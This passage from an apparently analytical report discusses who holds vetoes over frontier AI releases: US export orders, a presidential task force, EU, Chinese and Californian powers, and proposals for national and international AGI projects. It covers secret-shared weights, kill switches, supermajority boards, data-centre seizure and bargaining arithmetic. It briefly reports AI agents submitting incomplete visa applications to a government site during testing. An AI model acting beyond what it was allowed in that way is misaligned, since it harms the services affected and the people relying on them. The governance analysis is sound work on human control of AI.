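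The framework for voluntary inspections was due by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month and refused to publish it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists what developers still could not find out: what makes a model subject to review, when the thirty days begin, what justifies an extension, and what happens when the review period ends. By then, roughly 100 organisations had early access under unpublished criteria. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's established body for testing models, to stop publishing reports of its assessments.

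The government's legal powers had not grown. De Mooy notes that it could not force companies to hand over their models without invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. She thinks developers probably cooperated because they expected resisting to be worse for them.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking skill could reveal which attacks worry the government most. De Mooy answers that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. A developer then knows beforehand whether it faces a review, even if the methods are secret.

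The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a European regulator might have to judge an American model without the access American officials had.

### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September the largest AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027,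 to recommend what the government's role should be.

The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It cannot block a release itself, but its leaders run agencies that have their own powers. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will look for better ways to respond to AI failures, including by using the government's existing authorities. The export order is an example of how far an official can stretch an existing authority.

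Clayton has focused more on accidents than on launches. He wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and the force is considering mandatory incident reports. In one example he gave, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. He said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies repair their systems. Clayton has also rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

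On 3 December members of the force met representatives of six companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date. These steps give outsiders more information, but none makes a release depend on the government's consent. In December 2026 the federal veto still rested on the export power and on companies' fear that officials would use it again.

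A statute could give the government's veto a firmer legal basis or limit it, but a president who wants to keep his discretion can refuse to sign one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. Overriding Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin expects to be hard without weakening the bill.

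### Separate vetoes in Europe, China and California

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a veto over general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer for not complying. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge a fine in court. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so a model can be released and stay available unless the Commission acts.

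European developers can also read the criteria. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's public risk categories with the classified American test. De Mooy gives the EU's threshold for training compute as 10^25 operations. She warns that the threshold is only a screen, because developers can add dangerous abilities after the main training run with very little extra compute.

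China is also using export controls, as the Commerce Department did. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft, written with the science ministry, that would require a licence to export the weights and core technology of leading models. The requirement would apply to any model that met at least one of three tests, which ChinaTalk (2026) describes in detail.

| Test in the Chinese draft | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
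|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None (the largest training runs used about a fifth as much) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters, or weights | Four |
| Global top ten in performance, usage, safety or another measure | Unclear, because rankings disagree and the draft does not name one |

Regulators gave the public a month to comment on the draft. Exporters immediately had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including licences to foreign users and sales of companies to foreign owners. Registration informs the ministry of these transfers but does not let it block them, as an export licence requirement would.

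The draft exempts technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. It is less clear whether publishing new weights would need a licence. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. If so, the Chinese government would hold a key over open-weight releases by the developers that have relied most on such releases.

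California may add another veto inside the United States. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their successors. The state would still have to turn these proposals into law.

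Nobody designed these powers as a joint system, but a developer that wants to operate everywhere has to satisfy all of them. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to run a new three-trillion-parameter model in a European data centre. Under the draft, it would need a Chinese licence to export the weights, and the Commission could later make it withdraw the service. China and the Commission might use different tests and never discuss the model. For a developer that must launch in every market or not at all, this has the same effect as requiring all key holders to agree, which blocked 27% of safe models in the earlier example with three holders.

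A refusal in one country can also affect users elsewhere. The June order was about foreigners, but Americans lost Fable 5 too, and foreign governments whose citizens lost it had no say in the decision. Mondaq reports that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship. That could allow the company to comply with a future order without switching the model off for everyone.

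A refusal also prevents less harm when people can download a foreign model of similar ability. RANE warns that American restrictions could slow innovation at home and let Chinese rivals get ahead in developing and selling models.

### Arguments over government review

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Officials can also draw on intelligence about attackers that a developer lacks, and they do not profit from a launch. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, makes a milder case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require companies to work with the government.

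Critics doubt that the right people are doing the reviews. Anthropic said that other deployed models could already do what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, and that cyber defenders did such work routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, the shutdown prevented little harm. A White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. If the danger was as urgent as that account suggests, a ninety-minute deadline may have been sensible. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts because the government disclosed no specific threat.

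The Atlantic Council's criticism is partly about expertise. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department branch that issued the order, does not primarily evaluate models. CAISI does, but it is underfunded, has no confirmed director and cannot restrict a model. A second key holder who lacks expertise can do more harm than good, as the earlier example of a weak evaluator showed.

The Atlantic Council therefore proposes that the bureau restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding by CAISI. Congressional committees would receive the evidence within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The veto itself would need two keys, because neither body could shut down a model alone. However, both bodies belong to the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary might be able to turn both keys. The check would be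 stronger if CAISI were legally protected from the secretary's instructions.

Companies might also stop sharing test results if the results could lead to a shutdown. This worry already has some basis, since Mondaq reports that Anthropic had shown the government its model and cooperated on reducing the risks before receiving the order. The Atlantic Council recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer.

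Conner's main objection, in his article for the Center for American Progress, is political. Because the criteria are secret, he argues, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. It could also approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure, provide access to the courts and possibly allow a congressional override.

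Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon lends some support to the suspicion. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on how its models would be used. Emil Michael, who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed that one part of the government now treated Anthropic's models as too dangerous for its own use, while another treated them as too dangerous for foreigners. The dispute does not prove that the June order was retaliation, and the same Commerce Department had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release.

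The James Madison Institute worries more about what a government can demand once a company's revenue depends on official approval. Concessions might serve the public at first but later restrict speech. The known terms for restoring Fable 5 all concerned security, but they went well beyond fixing the flaw Amazon had found. Lutnick also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which could cover much more than hacking.

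Rasser replies to the charge that reviewers would become politicised or fall under the industry's influence. He argues that having no review agency is worse, because in June one company's unvalidated claims about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. He wants Congress to create a security review agency with its own emergency powers, adequate resources, safeguards against capture and the same process for every developer. He shows that improvising does not keep out politics or corporate interests, but not that Congress would design a better agency or that a president would leave it alone.

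Even a competent and honest reviewer can be too slow. Thirty days is a long time in a race between developers, and the executive order does not specify what happens afterwards. De Mooy wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons.

### When the government builds the model

If the government built the most capable model itself, its approval could no longer serve as an outside check. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a single American project to build artificial general intelligence under direct government control, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. The idea already has official supporters, including the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 urged a programme like the Manhattan Project.

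Hastings-Woodhouse would give the second key to a civilian-led board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or refuse training a large model at a new level of computing power, and using a trained model for particular kinds of research inside the project. Board members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff.

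The technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before and after the main training run, before internal use, and before the model gets access to further systems, data or computing power. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The project could continue past each checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board agreed, so unlike at OpenAI, it would stop if the board did not act. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

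Requiring a larger majority for approval lets fewer unsafe steps through but blocks more safe ones. Hastings-Woodhouse models the proposal on bodies including the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. With five independent members and the error rates used earlier, a simple majority would wrongly approve 5.8% of unsafe steps and wrongly block 0.9% of safe ones. If four of the five had to agree, wrong approvals would fall to 0.7%, but wrong blocks would rise to 8.1%. She suggests simple majorities for lower-risk decisions that the board can reverse, such as changes to reporting requirements, and supermajorities for deploying a new model internally or resuming training after a pause.

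Stopping would require far less agreement. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the final decision left to the board. The president could also order an immediate halt without anyone else's approval. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that an employee might halt a run as sabotage. Staff could instead submit requests for urgent review, but that might be too slow in an emergency.

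Earlier American bodies had less power over government projects. In 1945, four physicists advised the committee that considered the use of the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. The Energy Department must respond to recommendations from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse finds the closest precedent in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for nuclear reactors.

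She would confine the board to technical safety so that it does not become too powerful. It could halt a model but could not decide how to use one against a rival, or whether to negotiate with that rival after a pause. She concedes that safety is not fully separate from these strategic decisions, because fear of falling behind may affect how much risk the members tolerate.

The board would also need protection from the president whose project it restrains. The president nominates the members of the nuclear safety board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. A similar rule would make it harder to fill the AI board with loyalists, but the members' power to refuse would be weak if the president could dismiss them for using it. The project would also have the weights in its own data centres, so its leaders could ignore the board's vote. Congress could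 make that harder by requiring the project to keep the weights in secure enclaves that start only with the board's signature.

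## Sharing control among countries

A board in Washington could restrain an American AI project, but other countries would have no say in it. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that several governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, and includes a draft treaty. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies created in 1964 to run communications satellites.

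### Nine founders and their votes

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join by buying equity. Companies could buy equity too, but would get no votes. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop its models, and members would promise not to use more than 10^27 operations to train a model outside the project without its approval.

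Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither trained a model above the limit without permission nor attacked a member. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages.

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting constraints on the values that developers train into it. In the main proposal, these need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States can block any major decision because all other countries together have at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders can also block one. To pass one, the United States needs the consent of five other founders and enough votes to reach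 two-thirds.

The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes but not the founders' consent, so the United States would need only another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. If China had bought 15% of the equity, the two countries could publish the weights even if all eight other founders objected.

The allies could have even less influence, depending on who buys the equity. Forethought gives the United States 52% of the votes, but also makes votes proportional to equity and gives companies no votes. It does not explain what happens to the votes that companies' shares would have carried. If only the equity of voting countries counts, the American share of the votes rises above 52%.

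| Countries that vote | Equity with votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| The nine founders only | 67% | 77.6% |
| Founders and countries holding the reserved 10% | 77% | 67.5% |
| The same, plus countries that bought half of the 23% | 88.5% | 58.8% |
| The same, plus countries that bought all of the 23% | 100% | 52% |

On this reading, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself until voting equity reaches 78%. The project would probably start below that level, because it would sell the 23% in stages. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then release the weights without any ally's vote.

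If the companies' votes instead lapse but still count in the total, decisions become much harder to pass. The nine founders together hold 67%, barely more than two-thirds. Without votes from other members, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision.

### Who could decrypt the weights

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and distributing parts to all nine founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to decrypt the model. It suggests secret sharing as one way to do this. The arrangement is meant to stop the United States from taking the model for itself once the project has built AGI.

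Each founder counts equally toward unlocking the weights, but votes depend on equity. Six allies could therefore decrypt the weights without the United States. If the eight allies split their 15% equally, those six would hold 11.25% of the votes, too few to win even an ordinary decision.

Suppose Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea want to deploy a model that the United States is holding back. They lose the vote, but their shares are enough to decrypt the weights. They might claim that the United States broke the treaty first and that they are only protecting the project. The United States would answer that deploying without the required votes is itself a breach.

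The draft treaty also allows the opposite dispute. The United States and a few countries that bought equity could reach two-thirds of the votes for a deployment, while four founders refuse to supply their key shares. The model would then stay locked despite a valid vote. Forethought does not specify whether founders must hand over their key shares in that case. The main proposal mostly avoids this problem because six founders must already have consented, although one of them could still change its mind before decryption.

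The lock could match the main voting rule more closely if it required an American share plus shares from any five of the eight allies. The United States still could not decrypt the weights alone, but the allies would need its share, so it could keep the model locked indefinitely by withholding or destroying that share. The allies would have to decide whether they want only to prevent an American seizure or also to be able to continue without the United States.

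Forethought also leaves unclear whether each founder would receive a piece of the encrypted model or only a share of the decryption key. If founders received only key shares, six allies would also need a copy of the encrypted weights and enough chips to run the model. They might have the chips, since half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States.

A shared key controls only the first decryption, so the founders would also need secure enclaves or locked chips installed in every data centre before training began.

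### Who could use a kill switch

The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Forethought does not say whether one country could use a switch alone, whether it could shut down data centres in other countries, or whether the switch would pause the machines or destroy them.

If any founder could act alone, the switches would work quickly against an American takeover. But New Zealand could shut down a model that the other eight had approved, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Mistakes would also be more likely. If each founder had an independent 2% chance per year of using the switch wrongly, the chance of at least one doing so in any year would be about 17%. If six founders had to agree, mistakes would be rarer, but the United States could finish moving the weights while the others were still deciding.

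The founders could let one country order a short pause and require more of them to extend it, much as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for staff in a purely American project. A country that could renew its own pause indefinitely would have a permanent veto. The founders would also need to agree on who could restart the machines.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes, in a footnote to its newsletter version, that the United States would plausibly reject shared kill switches. It suggests instead that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be allowed to destroy its own if it believes others are breaking the agreement. A small founder could then do only limited damage. But the United States would keep all its own chips, even if every ally destroyed theirs.

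An earlier plan, proposed in *Taking control* (2023), would give a Multinational AGI Consortium a kill switch that could halt development or withdraw a model in an emergency. This would prevent one member from using it on a whim, but the country hosting the consortium might be able to seize the switch.

### Gaps in the draft treaty

The draft treaty mentions neither the kill switches nor the encryption, so a government that signed it as written would have no duty to install either.

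| Action | Main proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | US alone | US alone |
| Deploying a model or releasing its weights | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | Two-thirds of votes |
| Decrypting the weights | Any six founders | No provision |
| Using a kill switch | All founders have access, but the number required is unclear | No provision |
| Amending the treaty | No separate rule | Two-thirds of votes |
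| Withdrawing or settling a dispute | No provision | No provision |

Countries with two-thirds of the votes could change any part of the treaty, including how votes are distributed. The same majority must approve enforcement, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. An ally that believed the United States had broken the rules could not take the matter to a court or panel under the treaty. The draft also has no provisions for how an ally could leave or what would happen to its share of the weights.

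The draft's list of major decisions omits permission for large training runs outside the project and changes to the compute limit. Read literally, the draft lets the United States decide both with its ordinary majority, and so allow an American company to train a rival model. The company would still have to accept oversight to verify that it was not giving its model the ability to automate AI research.

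All these rules are temporary. The members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had been developed. The draft does not specify who would choose the committee. If that were an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone.

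The draft also doesn't specify how members would vote on the definitive arrangements, or which rules would apply if they missed the deadline. The interim rules would presumably continue, which would give the United States little reason to compromise.

Five years could also be too long. Forethought considers a scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. In that case, the project might make most of its important decisions under the interim rules.

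### How the original Intelsat shared power

Intelsat also began with temporary rules that favoured the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed in 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the satellites, which members estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, so traffic with places such as Hawaii and Guam raised the American share of the votes, which began at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%.

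Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then proceed with the support of those three countries, even if every European member objected.

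The 60-day rule gave the Europeans time to negotiate without letting them block a satellite launch forever. Forethought's AGI proposal has no equivalent rule. Such a rule might suit a hosted deployment, but not an open-weight release, because one side could get the release by waiting 60 days.

Intelsat's members reached most decisions unanimously, so the formal rules may rarely have determined the outcome. They could still have influenced the negotiations, because everyone knew which countries the United States would need if talks failed.

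The interim agreements required the American government to convene talks on permanent rules. They also set principles that those rules had to follow, such as that all parties must be able to help determine policy. Talks began in February 1969, and in 1970 Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis for a draft. Members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT, a private company that the American government had established, to Intelsat itself. The transfer could take until 1979.

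The United States accepted temporary dominance in Intelsat, a joint satellite project, and later gave up that dominance. But it still needed its partners after the satellites were in orbit, because other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The United States might need its allies much less once it had AGI in its own data centres.

Forethought argues that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, especially for chips and the machines that make them. That dependence is greatest while the project is buying equipment. Allies would therefore have more bargaining power before AGI than in the five years after it, when the draft treaty expects them to negotiate the permanent rules. They would do better to settle the future cap on American votes, and what happens if talks fail, before they supply most of the chips.

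### If a host seizes the data centres

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. If an American government took over those data centres, it would have the buildings, the power supply and probably many of the engineers. It could use the chips to train another model even if it could not decrypt the existing one.

The allies could respond with a kill switch, but if it relied on a signal from abroad, soldiers inside the data centre could disconnect it. Chips that stopped working unless several founders regularly renewed their permission would be harder to defeat, but only if they could withstand tampering by a state that had physical control of them.

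The allies could also threaten to stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment, or to close their markets to American AI products. These threats would make a seizure expensive, but a government that expected AGI to give it decisive military power might go ahead anyway. The model's training is another safeguard. The draft treaty suggests that the model should not be loyal to any one country or person. A model trained that way might refuse to help a government that had seized it, until the government retrained it.

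An ally could also seize data centres on its territory. The draft allows the non-American half of the computing power to be in a single founding country, which would then have almost as much hardware as the United States. Spreading that half among several allies would make such a seizure less valuable.

### Security with more members

Forethought acknowledges that involving more countries could make it harder to protect the project's secrets. But adding key holders doesn't necessarily make the stored weights easier to steal. If a thief had an independent 5% chance of stealing each founder's share, the chance of getting at least the six needed to decrypt the weights would be about one in a million. If each founder had the same chance of losing its share, the chance that too few shares remained to decrypt the weights would be about 0.06%.

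These figures are too optimistic if all nine founders use the same software, because one flaw could expose every share. An attacker might also ignore the shares and target a data centre where the model is running. Dividing the project's computers among several countries creates more such targets and gives more people physical access to them. The founders could limit this risk by running the most capable models at only a few sites, but the countries hosting those sites would then have more power over the project.

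### Whether the vetoes would be too slow

An international project would probably be more bureaucratic than an American one, and Forethought worries that it could fall behind competitors or make worse decisions. The ordinary voting rule partly addresses this by letting the United States order a pause or approve a security measure on its own, as long as the measure does not count as a major decision. But the draft does not define deployment, so members could disagree over whether every new internal use or significant update needed a two-thirds vote.

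The main proposal requires consent from the United States and at least five of the eight allied founders, which might not block many sound decisions. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that each founder independently approves 20% of unsafe models and refuses 10% of safe ones, and that the decision also gets enough votes. The founders would then approve only 0.2% of unsafe models and wrongly block about 10.5% of safe ones. The United States' refusals account for 10 percentage points of that 10.5%, and the allies' veto adds only about half a point.

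As before, the result assumes competent evaluators who do not all rely on the same test results (here, American ones). It also does not account for the time needed to brief nine governments or the possibility that an ally refuses for political reasons.

Forethought expects the project to have time for such decisions because it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies otherwise would. That should put it far enough ahead of competitors to slow down at dangerous moments. If a country outside the project were close behind, each week spent obtaining consent would be riskier.

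Forethought has since become more doubtful that an international project is desirable. It now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making models act as intended. If both are true, a monopoly that can slow development would be less useful, but it would still be bureaucratic and concentrate power.

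### Countries without a key

The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought admits that this is unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks a small group may be the only way to get meaningful international control that the United States would accept.

Other countries in good standing would receive some of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would have no share of the decryption key and no kill switch. The project would divide half of the reserved 10% of equity equally among countries and the other half by population. If every country qualified, India would get a little over 0.9% of the equity. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors.

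A country outside the project could lose these benefits if members with two-thirds of the votes decided it was no longer in good standing. Members would then cut it off from AI-related trade. Excluded countries could not block that decision, and the treaty gives them no way to enforce the promise about sovereignty.

China is the most difficult case. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes Washington would not accept China as one. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make Chinese membership more likely. As a member, China would have to stop training its own frontier models, and it would get a minority of the votes and no key to the weights. If China refused, the project would still face a major competitor.

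### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes making China an equal partner. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country falling behind in a race for military AI may attack before its rival gains a permanent advantage. Agreeing not to build advanced AI would mean giving up large civilian benefits, whereas sharing a finished model costs almost nothing. But each country could share a worse model and secretly keep a better one.

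Their solution is for both governments to fund a single laboratory and make it the best in the world. It could combine two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The laboratory would train one base model and tune a separate version for each country. The governments would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country that could run far more copies would have a large advantage even with the same model.

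Goldstein and Salib do not say how the two countries would vote, who would hold the weights or how either country could leave. These details determine whether the countries would share control or merely have equal access. If each received a usable copy, either could deploy or publish it alone. Giving both a copy might preserve the balance of power, but neither could stop the other from misusing the model.

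If the laboratory kept the weights and required both governments' consent, each government would have a real veto. Each would also have to trust the country hosting the servers, and a wider political dispute could stop the laboratory's work.

A joint laboratory also does not fully solve the problem of secret models. Goldstein and Salib welcome the exchange of ideas between the two countries' researchers, but those researchers could take what they learned to a secret national project, which might start from the joint model and improve it. Both governments would need to put most of their AI computing into the laboratory and let the other check that they had done so.

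### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, which is far less than either plan requires. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would tell the other.

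On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could help each government judge its own companies' models better, but it would not entitle either government to see the test results for a particular foreign model or to delay that model's launch.

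Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent described a more specific understanding on military AI, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That person would presumably belong to the country launching the operation, so the other country would have no veto.

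The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance. They have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

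Both countries continue to treat AI as a competition. Two days before the Shenzhen summit began, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the contest for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

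## What happens while the holders disagree

When key holders disagree, the model stays locked, an older version keeps running, or the model is released because a deadline has passed. Whichever outcome is the default, a holder who likes it can wait, while the other has to offer something to change it. Two companies with identical keys can therefore have very different bargaining power.

### A release worth 100 to one holder

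Suppose Alder has built a model and Birch holds the second key. Releasing the model would be worth, say, $100 million to Alder and would cost Birch $20 million, perhaps because Birch would share the blame for misuse.

If Alder cannot release the model without Birch, the two can make a deal in which Alder gives Birch a payment or safeguards worth between 20 and 100. Birch would do better to refuse anything below 20, and Alder would do better to abandon the release than give more than 100. The release creates a joint gain of 80. If the companies split it evenly, Alder gives Birch 60 and keeps 40, and Birch is also 40 better off after its loss of 20.

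If Alder may release the model unless both companies agree to hold it back, Birch loses 20 and gets nothing in return. Birch cannot pay Alder enough to hold the model back, because Alder would want at least 100 and stopping the release is worth only 20 to Birch. The model is released under either rule, so the default here affects only how the companies share the gain.

With a more harmful model, the default can also determine whether the release happens. Suppose release would cost Birch 130. If the default is no release, Birch will refuse, since Alder can offer at most 100. But if the default is release, Birch has to pay Alder between 100 and 130 to prevent it. A small evaluator or a charity would not have the money, so the model would be released even though it did more harm than good.

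Safeguards can increase the two companies' joint gain. If Alder spends 10 on safeguards that cut Birch's loss from 20 to 5, the joint gain rises from 80 to 85. A payment between them would only divide the same 80 differently and leave the model as dangerous as before. The companies might also agree to a release that harms other people. If the public would lose 150, Alder and Birch would still gain 80 between them and have reason to go ahead. A holder whose job is to protect the public should therefore be allowed to demand safeguards but not to accept payment.

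The companies can also miss a deal that would benefit both. The release would cost Birch only 20, but Birch may claim 90 to get a better price. If Alder values the release at 80 and believes the claim, it will reject the deal, and the two companies will lose a joint gain of 60.

### Who can wait longer

Delay usually hurts the developer more than the other holder. Suppose the release's value to Alder falls by 10 each month because rivals are catching up. After six months the release is worth 40 to Alder, and the joint gain has fallen from 80 to 20. After eight months the joint gain is zero.

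In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of bargaining in which two parties take turns making offers. Suppose Alder and Birch exchange one offer a month. A gain that arrives a month later is worth 10% less to Alder but only 1% less to Birch. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side just as much as it could get by refusing and making its own offer a month later. If x is Alder's part of the 80 when Alder makes the offer, and y is Birch's part when Birch does, then

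80 − x = 0.99y and 80 − y = 0.9x

which gives x ≈ 7.3. Alder keeps about 7 of the 80 and has to pay Birch about 93. If a month's delay reduced the gain by 1% for both, Alder would keep about 40.

In this model the parties agree at once because each knows how patient the other is. Real disputes last longer partly because neither party knows this, and each can hold out to appear patient. The model is therefore more reliable about which party the split favors than about the exact split.

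How long each holder can wait depends on what it gains or loses in the meantime. During the Fable 5 shutdown, for example, Anthropic lost business every day and the Commerce Department did not. Birch can wait especially long if it sells a competing model, but it might be in more of a hurry if its customers needed the new model to find security flaws. If the model comes out automatically on a certain date, waiting gives Birch no leverage, because Alder only has to wait for that date.

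### Keeping the model back, or letting part of it run

The simplest default while the holders disagree is not to release the model. This suits open-weight publication because the holders can still publish the weights later. Its weakness is that delay puts pressure on Alder.

The holders can reduce this pressure by letting the existing model run while they argue about its successor. Suppose the older model would keep bringing Alder 70 of the 100, so that the new one adds only 30. Any deal must then give Birch between 20 and 30, and an even split gives it 25 instead of 60. Birch still has its veto but gains much less by using it to bargain. This default is a poor choice if the dispute is about a danger found in the existing model.

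Restricted access gives Alder part of the benefit and can produce evidence that settles the dispute. For example, Alder might gain 40 and Birch lose 2 from a service for a few vetted customers. Full release would then add 60 to Alder's gain and 18 to Birch's loss. To split the additional net gain of 42 evenly, Alder would give Birch 39, which covers Birch's further loss of 18 and leaves each holder 21 better off than under restricted access.

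Alder can abuse restricted access by adding customers until almost everyone has it, and Birch can do so by repeatedly insisting on another month of testing. The contract should therefore cap the number of users, list what they may do and specify the evidence that would end the trial. Access to weights can't be restricted this way once outsiders hold copies, but a hosted trial can come before an open-weight release.

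### What silence means after a deadline

A deadline forces the holders to decide only if missing it has a consequence. The contract could treat Birch's silence as consent or as refusal, and under either rule Birch can still refuse before the deadline. The sixty-day clause in the first example was harsher, because the hosted service would open even if Birch objected on the first day.

The choice matters most when reviews are often late. Suppose Alder and Birch have the same error rates as before, and Birch misses the deadline for 30% of both safe and unsafe models.

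| Rule | Wrong release (unsafe model) | Wrong block (safe model) |
|---|---|---|
| Birch always answers in time | 4% | 19% |
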